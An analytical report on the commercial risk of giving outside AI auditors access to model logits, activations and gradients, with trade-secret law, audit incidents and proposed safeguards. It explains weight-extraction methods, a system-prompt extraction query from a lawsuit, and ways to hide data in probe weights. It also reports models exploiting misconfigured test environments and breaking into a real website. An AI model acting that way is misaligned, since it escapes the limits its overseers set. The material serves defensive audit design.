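RAND concentrated on weights because they combine everything that goes into a model, including computing power, training data and improvements in method. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Anyone reproducing such a model has to pay for all of this again. Someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture, which might be inferable from the weights themselves, and enough computers to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a competitor could then fine-tune the model or sell access to it at almost no extra cost.

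The saving shrinks as training gets cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, if computing prices stayed the same, a rival using the latest methods could match a $78 million model for about $39 million after eight months and about $10 million after two years.

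The commercial advantage may fade even faster, because customers want the newest model. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that copiers want the newest model too.

Part of a model is worth much less than its share of the weights would suggest. A final layer can't generate text by itself, and in the experiment by Long and colleagues, the attacker needed a lot of further training to make mismatched blocks work together.

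### Architecture

An engineer could memorise the whole architecture of Llama 3 70B, which consists of a few numbers, such as its width and its numbers of blocks and attention heads, and the names of some standard components. RAND considers architecture harder to secure than weights for this reason, and because many researchers and engineers need to know it.

Developers of open-weight models have to publish these details because nobody could run the models without them. OpenAI published them for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, but none of them for GPT-4.

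Rivals can already copy published designs that work well, so a closed model's details are commercially sensitive mainly where they differ from those designs. Competitors would learn little from finding out that a leading model has a width of 8,192, but they might skip months of experiments if they learned that it divides work among its expert subnetworks in an unusual way. A rival could also use the model's size to estimate its running cost, and so how far the developer could afford to cut prices.

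Most of this value lasts only while the model is current. That may be why OpenAI asked Carlini's group to withhold only the widths of its newer models. A new component that improves every later model would keep its value longer.

### Training methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for unpublished know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. The term covers architectural inventions, training techniques, ways of selecting data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it efficiently, but not the weights or the raw data.

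A rival that steals a training method can use it to improve every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give it one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A competitor who had learned the technique before its publication would have had nothing to sell immediately, but could have made each of its later models more useful. To use such a method, a rival also needs computers, data and skilled engineers. A company without them could still sell the secret to one that has them.

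The eight-month estimate gives a rough way to value a method. One that halves the computing power needed for training is worth eight months of average progress, while one that saves 10 per cent is worth about five weeks. But researchers published many of the most important advances during the period the estimate covers, including the transformer. A rival who stole nothing would also have benefited from much of that progress, so the estimate doesn't show how much of a developer's lead comes from secrets.

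How long a secret method stays valuable depends on how soon a better one replaces it and how soon someone else discovers it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, this can take from weeks to years. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose own improvements in method, along with distillation, helped its models match leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. The comparison probably makes DeepSeek look more efficient than it was, because its $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research. Analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

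A valuable method can also be short enough to explain in conversation. The idea behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call, and a researcher can take such an idea to a new job without copying a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which methods can leak, including model extraction. The experts at their workshop consistently ranked human sources as the greatest threat, including employees who say too much at conferences or in casual conversation. These rankings reflect the judgement of about 20 people rather than a count of known leaks. RAND's earlier interviewees also disagreed widely about how plausible model extraction is.

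There is also a technical reason to expect this pattern, because a model's activations record what happens when it processes a prompt, and most training methods play no part in that. An observer can see how a mixture-of-experts model selects its experts, because this selection happens for every token. The observer can't see which optimiser the developer used to turn gradients into weight changes, how the developer divided its budget between a larger model and more data, or which web pages it discarded. These decisions affected the weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of a developer's innovations. But developers can arrive at similar models in different ways, and none of the extraction attacks described so far recovers a training recipe.

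Some methods for running a model are detectable without internal access. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. This speeds up replies, so a customer might detect the method by timing them.

A developer can also leak its methods by training a model on its own code and documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant could reveal restricted techniques to people who aren't allowed to open the files. An auditor testing such a model could learn a training method from its ordinary text replies, even if the developer withheld logits and activations.

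### Training data

RAND points out that developers often scrape their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they don't have exclusive control of it. A rival can collect much of the same text, but will find it harder to learn which sources the developer kept, how it filtered them and in what proportions it mixed them. Some data is exclusive to the developer, such as problems it commissioned from experts or ratings it collected from users.

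A good filter should stay useful longer than a set of weights, because a developer can apply it to new text for each new model. The best mixture may change as models and their uses change.

Developers already have to disclose some of this information in Europe. According to the law firm Steptoe, Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires them to keep documentation of how they trained and tested their models, which authorities can inspect on request, and to summarise their training content. A rival would learn much less from a summary than from the exact data proportions and filtering rules. In March 2026, the European Parliament called for an itemised list of the copyrighted works used.

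### Reasoning, prompts, classifiers and unreleased abilities

Hidden reasoning is valuable to a rival mainly as training data, though OpenAI's study suggests that only well-funded rivals would keep the advantage it gives. An auditor's few hundred transcripts would be a poor substitute for the millions of exchanges that Anthropic says copiers have collected. Hidden reasoning also loses value once the rival's own models reason equally well.

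A system prompt is a short set of instructions that a rival could use immediately. It may be much of what distinguishes a company that builds its product on someone else's model, but it matters less to the model's developer. If the prompt leaks, its owner can rewrite it in an afternoon but can't stop a rival from using the old version.

Safety classifiers are models that screen for dangerous requests or attempts to copy a model. A competitor who obtained one would save some development work. Someone who wanted to evade it would gain more, because they could privately reword a request until the classifier no longer flagged it. The developer can respond by retraining the classifier.

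Some classifiers are simple enough to reconstruct. For example, a single-layer classifier that reads Llama 3 70B's residual stream and returns a score has 8,192 weights and one constant. An auditor who saw the activations and the exact scores could solve for all of them from 8,193 suitable examples. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used the same calculation to copy private layers added to public models. An auditor who saw only whether the score had crossed a threshold would need many more examples.

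Knowing that a rival has solved a problem can be valuable even without knowing how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. A competitor that learned of an ability before release could start work sooner, but that advantage disappears when the developer releases the model. Anyone who tests a model before release can learn about its abilities from its text replies.

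### What counts as a trade secret

Trade-secret law can cover any of these assets. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for federal trade-secret law, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The law covers intangible information, so a recipe can qualify whether it is in a file or in an engineer's memory.

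The EU's test is similar. According to a summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. People who normally work with such information must not generally know it "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A training recipe could therefore qualify even if other researchers had published every technique in it, as long as the combination was secret.

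It's unclear whether the width of gpt-3.5-turbo would have counted as a trade secret in early 2024, when any customer could estimate it for under $1,000. OpenAI could have argued that customers had no right to run the attack, and customers could have replied that the width was readily available. If OpenAI had confirmed the number publicly, it would no longer have been secret.

A company does not lose trade secret protection by sharing a secret with someone who has a duty to keep it. The US Supreme Court explained this in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974, reproduced by WIPO). Harshaw Chemical had spent 17 years and over $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements left and formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which grew a crystal of the same size within eight months of its founding.

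The court's main holding was that state trade-secret law did not conflict with federal patent law. It also explained that an owner keeps protection after revealing a secret in confidence to employees who need it or to a company that licenses it. The same reasoning should apply to an auditor who has agreed to keep what they learn confidential.

An auditor who then used or disclosed the secret without permission would be liable under the U.S. Code, even though the developer had given them access. A rival who used it knowing that the auditor had broken such a duty would also be liable. But the law protects the developer only if it can prove what happened, which may be difficult if the secret is an idea someone mentioned in conversation.

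**Reverse engineering.** American law allows people to discover a secret independently or by reverse engineering (studying a finished product to work out how it was made), but not by breaching a duty of secrecy. An auditor who had promised not to reconstruct the weights would therefore find it harder to rely on this exception than an ordinary buyer who had taken a product apart.

European law is more explicit about such promises. Article 3 of the EU's trade secrets directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), allows people to study or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty to limit what they learn. The directive's preamble confirms that a contract can forbid reverse engineering, although other laws may restrict such contracts.

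The preamble also treats it as lawful for auditors to acquire trade secrets during audits required by law, though they must still respect any duty of confidentiality. Companies can't use the directive to avoid laws that oblige them to give information to public authorities, and the directive should not prevent someone from revealing a secret in the public interest to expose wrongdoing. A developer that agrees to an audit voluntarily has to rely more on its contract with the auditor.

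### Court cases on AI systems

American courts have not settled whether extracting information from an AI system by prompting it breaches trade-secret law. Steptoe describes a case filed in June 2025 in which OpenEvidence, which offers a medical AI assistant, accused its competitor Doximity and others of trying to obtain the assistant's system prompt. One query asked whether the antibiotic bacitracin was a beta-lactam and then told the assistant to give its prompt. The defendants later admitted causing queries about a system prompt.

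The defendants argued that the prompt couldn't be secret if anyone could ask for it. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims before the court ruled on that argument. The court later declined to dismiss its breach-of-contract claims, which allowed them to proceed but was not a finding of breach.

In a separate case, OpenEvidence accused Veracity-Health of using more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build a copy of its model. OpenEvidence sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but not for theft of trade secrets. Steptoe suggests this may be because users can see a model's replies, which makes them hard to call secret.

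Neither case involved logits, activations or gradients. An auditor reading activations would also be in a different legal position from Doximity, because the public cannot access activations and the developer would normally have imposed a duty of confidentiality first.

A patent would protect an invention even against people who discovered it independently, but the developer would have to publish how it works. Steptoe suggests patents for features that outsiders can observe anyway. Patents would be a poor choice for a training method that leaves few visible traces.

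### What each kind of access reaches

The table assumes a permissive interface that returns complete logits, the activations on both sides of every weight matrix, and gradients both inside the network and at its inputs. "Direct" means someone can simply read the information. "Inferable" means they can work out at least part of it using a published attack or a standard calculation. "Not shown" means none of the research discussed so far provides a way to obtain it.

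| Asset | Logits | Activations | Gradients | Documents or staff interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Inferable (final layer only) | Inferable | Inferable | Not shown |
| Architecture | Inferable (mainly width) | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Training methods | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Direct |
| Individual training texts | Inferable | Inferable | Inferable | Direct |
| Data mixture | Not shown | Not shown | Inferable (rough shares) | Direct |
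| Hidden reasoning and system prompts | Inferable | Inferable | Inferable | Direct |
| Safety classifiers | Not shown | Inferable (if simple) | Inferable (if simple) | Direct |
| Unreleased capabilities | Direct | Inferable | Inferable | Direct |

Several of these entries depend on details of the interface. Gradients reveal the architecture directly only if they include weight gradients, which have the same dimensions as the weight matrices. The entries for safety classifiers assume that the interface also returns the classifier's scores or gradients through the classifier. An auditor can recover hidden text only if the interface covers the part of the conversation that contains it. The rough shares of the data mixture come from membership tests, which need examples of text already known to be in the training data.

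The entries for weights combine very different cases. Someone who sees the activations on both sides of every matrix could in principle solve for the weights, but no known method recovers them from the residual stream alone.

Training methods and data choices are mostly at risk when outsiders can read internal documents or talk to staff. If a developer's main advantage is its training recipe, returning activations from a finished model would reveal little of that advantage, apart from any new architectural components. An evaluator who read the developer's experiment logs or interviewed its researchers could learn much more. The employee-like access that Anthropic says it gave METR could carry this risk, depending on which files and conversations it included.

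Internal access reveals a model's architecture more easily than its weights, which it exposes only under narrower conditions. But the architecture is often of limited value, and losing the weights would harm the developer far more. An auditor who asks for the residual stream therefore poses less commercial risk than one who asks for the inputs and outputs of every matrix, although a contract might describe both as access to activations.

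## How much exposure does an audit add to what already exists?

Every outside auditor needs an account, and often a laptop and somewhere to store results, all of which give an intruder more to attack. The auditor may also be careless or dishonest. The losses can be permanent, because a developer can change a stolen password but can't make leaked weights or training methods secret again. This argument applies even if auditors are as trustworthy as employees, since giving more people access creates more chances of a leak.

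Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that began in April to reduce the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Giving evaluators accounts on the same systems would partly undo that work.

Developers have made the commercial argument themselves. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic considers information about its computing power and training commercially sensitive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". In 2021, while lobbying the European Union, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading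 its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. NTIA, a US government agency, also accepts in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse.

Casper and colleagues reply that developers can reduce the risk to about the level they already accept from common practices. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They agree that deeper access could expose valuable secrets to leaks, theft or sabotage,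 but think developers can manage this risk.

Neither paper measures how often audits leak. The comparison with financial auditing is imperfect, because few accountants could build a client's product after reading its books, whereas an AI evaluator may have the skills to use a developer's training method. Casper and colleagues concede that, without new laws, developers may find it harder to hold auditors to their promises than to hold their own staff to theirs. Both papers have authors from organisations that evaluate models. These organisations have an interest in wider access, just as developers have one in narrower access.

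### The evidence behind the warning about white-box access

Charnock and colleagues think leaks through evaluators are unlikely, but they write that white-box access carries "the most significant security risks". They reason that activations and gradients could help an evaluator recover a model's internal parameters, its embedding layers or even its weights, and they cite one paper for each.

| Cited as evidence for recovering | Paper | What the attack recovered | What the attacker saw |
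|---|---|---|---|
| Internal parameters | Milli and colleagues | A two-layer ReLU network | Gradients and outputs |
| Embedding layers | Carlini and colleagues | The final layer of two OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates | Logprobs that any customer could request |
| Weights | Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues | One private layer on top of the public model BERT | Log probabilities for each class |

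None of these attacks used the target's internal activations, and only the attack by Milli and colleagues used gradients. The other two relied on output scores, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. In the paper cited for "weights", the attackers recovered about 2,300 parameters in the three-class test. They already had a public version of the other 110 million, but a closed frontier model has no public version to start from.

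The three papers therefore don't show that an auditor with white-box access could recover a large model. A better argument for the warning is that someone who reads the inputs and outputs of every matrix could in principle solve for the weights by least squares.

However, this calculation requires only read access to activations, which Charnock and colleagues allow at the grey-box level. White-box access is still the riskiest level because it includes everything below it. But a developer that allowed all grey-box access and refused all white-box access could give away the data needed to compute the weights while blocking requests that would reveal much less.

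### An audit's workload and an attacker's budget

Honest audit work can easily produce more data than an attack needs. Suppose an auditor wants to train a lie detector on a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, and records the residual stream at one point halfway through the network for a million tokens (an assumed number). At 8,192 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the recording is 16.4 GB.

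Solving for the first FFN matrix in a block takes about 0.6 GB of recordings, and the auditor has 27 times that much data. But the auditor's recording isn't enough to solve for any matrix, because it contains only what passes between two blocks, not the inputs and outputs of a single matrix. A developer that monitored only the size of downloads would question this auditor and could miss someone who took 0.6 GB of a matrix's inputs and outputs.

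The same million tokens would give very different results at other points in the model.

| What the auditor records | Size | What it determines in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one point mid-network | 16.4 GB | No matrix |
| Residual stream before and after one block | 32.8 GB | No matrix, by any published method |
| One FFN's hidden units and output | 73.7 GB | The block's last FFN matrix, from 28,672 tokens |
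| Complete logits | 257 GB | The width, and the final layer up to a change of coordinates, from about 8,200 tokens |
| Final hidden state and complete logits | 273 GB | The final layer exactly, from 8,192 tokens |
| Inputs and outputs of every matrix | About 22 TB | All the blocks' weights, from 28,672 tokens |

Even the residual stream is safer to expose at some points than at others. Before the first block it can reveal the embedding table, and after the last block it reveals the final layer if the interface also returns complete logits. Each of these tables has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5 per cent of the model.

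Some honest research needs the same data as an attack. An auditor who studies individual hidden units in an FFN has to record those units, and may also want the FFN's output to see their effect. A million tokens provide 35 times as many positions as the auditor would need to solve for the FFN's last matrix. That matrix is 0.3 per cent of the model, so a developer could allow such a study in a few blocks without exposing much. If it allowed the study in all 80 blocks, the auditor could solve for about 27 per cent of the weights.

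An auditor with complete logits could find a model's width from about a dozen pages of text. The attack in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" needed up to 40 million queries to do this for a gpt-3.5 model. In early 2024, such an audit would have added little exposure, because customers could already run that attack for at most $800. An audit would add more today for GPT-6 Astra, which returns no logprobs to customers.

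The auditor could also use the logits for distillation, but would have only a small amount of data. By Interconnects' estimate, the exchanges in Anthropic's February accusations would contain at least 150,000 times as many tokens as this example. The extra detail in full logits might not make up for that difference.

### What outside evaluators have received

Outside evaluators had little time and limited access in 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 before release had a week or less, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators rarely had access to a model's internals and often had to work from its outputs, sometimes with its reasoning. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside assessors secure access to early checkpoints.

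The two companies also let a direct competitor test their models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes an exercise, announced in August 2025, in which each company evaluated the other's public models and relaxed some of the safeguards around its own. By then, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. But according to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models*, Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

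In September 2026, both companies promised to embed evaluators with access like an employee's. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

| Developer | Evaluator | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal tools |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Review of one chapter of a risk report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
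| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a research lab | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, an interpretability company | Analysis of models' internals during training runs |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Infobae adds that Anthropic's staff can otherwise talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Excluding the architecture makes sense if the worry is that an evaluator could memorise it, but the exclusion would be hard to maintain if METR's staff could read raw activations, because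 they could work out most of the architecture by counting the layers and the activations in each.

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, technical documentation and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible.

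OpenAI has agreed in principle to show outsiders material that could do more damage if leaked than a recording of the residual stream, because source code and conversations with engineers can reveal training methods. But it has kept considerable control over what they see. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and Transluce will have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

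Goodfire's work depends most clearly on reading a model's internals. But ITPro reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, so it will act partly as a supplier to OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but finds their access narrower than promised, as do many safety researchers.

### Dishonest and careless auditors

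An interface that returned the inputs and outputs of every weight matrix would be the most useful kind to an auditor trying to steal a model. The auditor would still have to calculate the weights, which no one has published doing for a large model, and get at least 137 GB of them out of the building. An employee with access to the weights could just copy the file. A rival with no contact inside the company could try distillation through fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says several have done, without having to become a trusted evaluator.

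There are also few embedded evaluators. METR has six people at Anthropic, which moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work this year. Headcount is only a rough guide, though, because six evaluators with broad access may see more than hundreds of employees who each work on one product. Evaluators also have a lot to lose, since their work depends on developers letting them in. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. She worried that this would discourage criticism, but evaluators' dependence on access should also discourage theft.

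Carelessness is a more realistic danger, and evaluators have already made serious mistakes. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests because a third party's misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. OpenAI describes a similar mistake in tests by the evaluator Irregular. The models were told to attack a fictional target whose name happened to match a real domain, and one broke into the real website.

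These incidents involved models reaching the outside world, not secrets reaching a rival. But a team that leaves a test environment open by mistake could also expose a folder of recorded activations. Anthropic writes that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

Developers also make careless mistakes. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found that models had made use of misconfigurations in several of its own environments, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. An audit therefore adds one more organisation that can make this kind of mistake. The added risk depends largely on whether the auditor keeps recordings on its own computers or leaves them on the developer's. Losing activations recorded from the auditor's own test prompts would do much less harm than losing those recorded from customers' conversations,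 because someone could reconstruct the customers' text from them.

### A stolen or shared account

An intruder can misuse an auditor's access even if the auditor is honest, and this can take little skill. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced it. They got access partly because one of them was a third-party contractor.

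IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that the group said it had guessed the model's online location from the format of earlier Anthropic addresses and from details leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. Jeff Brown, a security specialist at IANS, blamed the unauthorised access on the contractor, predictable web addresses and shared credentials, and said it involved "no model extraction wizardry". Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems.

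eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic had shared Mythos with a small group of business partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, and was investigating access through a vendor's environment. Developers can fairly cite this as evidence that outsiders' accounts are a weak point, but it is also evidence that the weak point already existed. Cloud companies that run a developer's models also have accounts, some of them on the machines that hold the weights. An audit would add an evaluator's account to those the developer already has to protect.

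An account's permissions matter more than who owns it. The Discord group apparently gained use of a model, so they could ask it questions but did not have its weights. Someone who took over an account that returned only residual-stream activations would be in a similar position. If the account returned the inputs and outputs of every weight matrix, they could try to compute the weights. If it belonged to an employee with access to the weights, they could try to download the weights directly.

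The public record is a poor guide to how often secrets leak through audits. A developer might never discover that an evaluator had passed on a training method, and if it did, it would have little reason to tell anyone. Known incidents therefore probably overrepresent visible failures, such as a hacked website.

### Auditors who work for competing developers

An evaluator can reveal a secret by accident, without copying anything. Suppose one developer shows an evaluator that a certain kind of training task makes its models unusually good at programming. A month later, the evaluator asks a competitor whether it has checked that kind of task for safety problems. The competitor could infer from the question alone that the task is worth investigating.

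Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently transfer such tacit knowledge, and Brundage and colleagues note the same concern about shared auditors. Developers already share evaluators. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo, now embedded at OpenAI, also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Few organisations have the expertise for this work, so developers will probably have to keep sharing them.

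Reuters reports that the measures under discussion in October included having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. OpenAI's published protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

The most similar existing exposure comes from researchers who change jobs. A researcher may take years of knowledge to a competitor and then work full time building its models. An evaluator usually sees less, for a shorter time, and doesn't build models for the next client. But an evaluator can see the current methods of two competitors within weeks, while a researcher who leaves knows only their former employer's methods, which go out of date.

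The risk also depends on the evaluator's other business. Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. That argument is about independence, but it also applies to secrets, because a large consultancy has more uses for what it learns than a small non-profit that only tests models.

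Employees can also give evaluators information without the developer's approval. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

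When evaluators are embedded with a developer, their conversations with staff probably add more exposure than any other part of the audit. Refusing every request for logits, activations and gradients would not remove this risk. An evaluator who worked only through an interface and never spoke to the engineers would have far less know-how to carry to the next client.

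## Which safeguards limit leakage, and what do they cost the audit?

Most auditors don't need a permanent copy of a model's activations, so a developer can run the auditor's code on its own servers and release only the results. This stops the auditor from taking away bulk recordings, but someone has to check what the results contain.

### Releasing results instead of recordings

If the lie detector in the earlier example is trained on the developer's server, only its weights have to leave. The detector could be a linear probe, a single-layer classifier with one weight for each entry of the activation vector. For a vector with 8,192 entries, the weights take up about 16 KB at 16 bits each, a millionth of the 16.4 GB of activations the auditor would record from a million tokens to train the probe.

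Without the recordings, the auditor can't work off-site to solve for weight matrices, train substitute blocks or reconstruct customers' conversations. But a dishonest auditor could put other data in the file. The table shows what would fit for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B. The table's entries include a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features.

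| Result released | Size | What would fit in the same space |
|---|---|---|
| A probe's accuracy, to one decimal place | 10 bits | The model's number of blocks |
| Linear probe | 16 KB | One row of a weight matrix, or about 2,700 words of hidden text |
| Sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features | 2.1 GB | All the weights in one block |
| Residual stream for a million tokens | 16.4 GB | All the weights in nine blocks |

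Copying out the weights of all 80 blocks would take more than 8 million probe-sized files, but a single file of that size could hold a system prompt or a description of the architecture.

Someone at the developer has to read the auditor's code, because the same calculation can train a legitimate probe or steal the model's weights. An auditor can train a probe with least squares, which finds the probe weights that best predict a label, such as 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth. If the auditor replaces the labels with the values that one hidden unit receives, and trains on the inputs to the matrix that produces those values, the same code returns that unit's row of the matrix. The reviewer should therefore check where the labels come from.

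The developer can also test the probe on new examples, since a stolen row of weights passed off as a probe would probably detect lies poorly. But an auditor could hide data in the last few bits of each weight of a working probe. Four bits per weight would hold 4 KB, or about 700 words. The developer can destroy this data by rounding the weights, or keep the probe on the server and release only its accuracy.

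Reviewing an auditor's code before it runs adds time to the audit. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2, a small open model, on five rows of a biology dataset. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and data, and both organisations approved the code before it ran on the real ones. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including 71 seconds of computation.

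A half-hour wait for approval is reasonable for a fixed benchmark, but it would severely slow exploratory work, in which an auditor may run dozens of small experiments a day and choose each one after seeing the last. A developer could approve a set of standard tools once and let auditors combine them freely, but new methods would still have to wait. Auditors would also be unable to browse raw activations for patterns they hadn't thought to test for. Debugging would be slower too, because the developer would have to filter error messages, which often contain matrix dimensions.

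The same approach works for training data. EleutherAI, a research non-profit, hosted a private training dataset for a demonstration of how outsiders can run their own safety evaluations without seeing proprietary information. Both the demonstration and the 2024 pilot used PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined.

### Limiting what leaves the server

If auditors do need recordings, a cap on outgoing data limits how much of the model they can take, whatever method they use. A total cap of 1 GB would let an auditor copy at most 0.7 per cent of the weights in Llama 3 70B's blocks, or about 3 per cent if the developer stored each weight in 4 bits. The same gigabyte would hold residual-stream vectors for about 61,000 tokens, which is enough for many probes.

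It would also hold roughly 250 million tokens of text. That is far fewer than the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset, but a developer might want a lower cap on hidden reasoning. The cap has to cover all of an auditor's accounts and any later audits, or the auditor could copy the model a part at a time. The cap doesn't protect secrets short enough to memorise.

A developer can also withhold either the inputs or the outputs of each weight matrix, so that least squares can't recover the weights. Returning only the residual stream between blocks does this for the matrices inside the blocks. Probes and steering work as before, but auditors can't study individual hidden units or attention heads. A rival could still train substitute blocks on the recorded activations, and anyone with those recordings could still recover the text of a prompt.

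The developer has to consider what an auditor could calculate as well as what the interface returns. An auditor who has the residual stream can normalise it to get the query matrix's exact input, so an interface that returned both the stream and the queries would expose the matrix. Tables of attention weights carry a similar risk, because the logarithm of an attention weight is the score that Bhattamishra and colleagues' method solves for, apart from a constant for each token. These restrictions also have to apply across sessions, since an auditor could record the stream one day and the queries the next, using the same prompts.

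### Rotating the coordinates

A developer could instead apply a secret rotation to the residual stream before showing it to anyone. In the earlier least-squares example, the secret matrix had rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and mapped (1, 2) to (4, 6) and (3, 1) to (7, 3). If the developer rotates the inputs by 90 degrees, the observer sees (−2, 1) and (−1, 3) with the same outputs, and least squares gives a matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 0).

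None of the rows match the original, but the matrix gives the right output for every rotated input. In general, if the developer shows Rx instead of x, the observer recovers WRᵀ instead of W, and

(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx.

If the developer uses one rotation for the whole stream, the original weights stay hidden, but all the recovered matrices still fit together into a model that behaves exactly like the original.

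Giving each block its own rotation helps only a little, because an observer who sees the same vectors in both sets of coordinates can work out the conversion by least squares. A new rotation for every prompt would defeat ordinary least squares on short prompts. It would also ruin probes, because the direction that represents lying would change with each prompt.

A fixed rotation barely hinders auditors, since probes and steering work equally well in any coordinates. Giving each auditor a different rotation might also help a developer trace leaks, because the developer could check which rotation matched a leaked recording. The developer could shuffle the hidden units of an FFN but not rotate them, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately.

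### Write access, noise and logs

Limits on write access block attacks that depend on chosen inputs, such as reading a matrix one column at a time or measuring an FFN's curvature, but they don't block least squares.

A developer might let auditors add vectors to the residual stream but not replace it. This restriction is weak unless the developer also limits the size of the added vector. If the vector is much larger than the stream, the output of the next normalisation step depends almost entirely on the vector, so the auditor has in effect set the next layer's input.

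Auditors often test what causes a behaviour by copying an activation from one prompt into another. The server can do this without letting the auditor supply any activation values. Latent-space attacks are harder to support because they search for vectors that no real prompt produces. The server could run the search itself and return only the model's replies, but the auditor would then have less freedom to adapt the method.

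Rounding and noise slow most attacks that rely on precise numbers, but Hasan and Vassilev's attack worked again despite both when they took larger steps. An attacker using least squares needs 100 times as many tokens to offset ten times as much noise. A data cap makes noise more effective, unless the auditor can average the noisy numbers on the server and export only the answer. Noise also forces honest auditors to average, and they may miss small effects.

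Logs can help a developer notice a leak and prove who was responsible, but they can't stop one. Charnock and colleagues recommend logging who connected and what they did, using temporary accounts that expire automatically, and limiting permissions to what each evaluator needs. A monitoring program could flag requests that cover both sides of a matrix, or thousands of nearly identical inputs.

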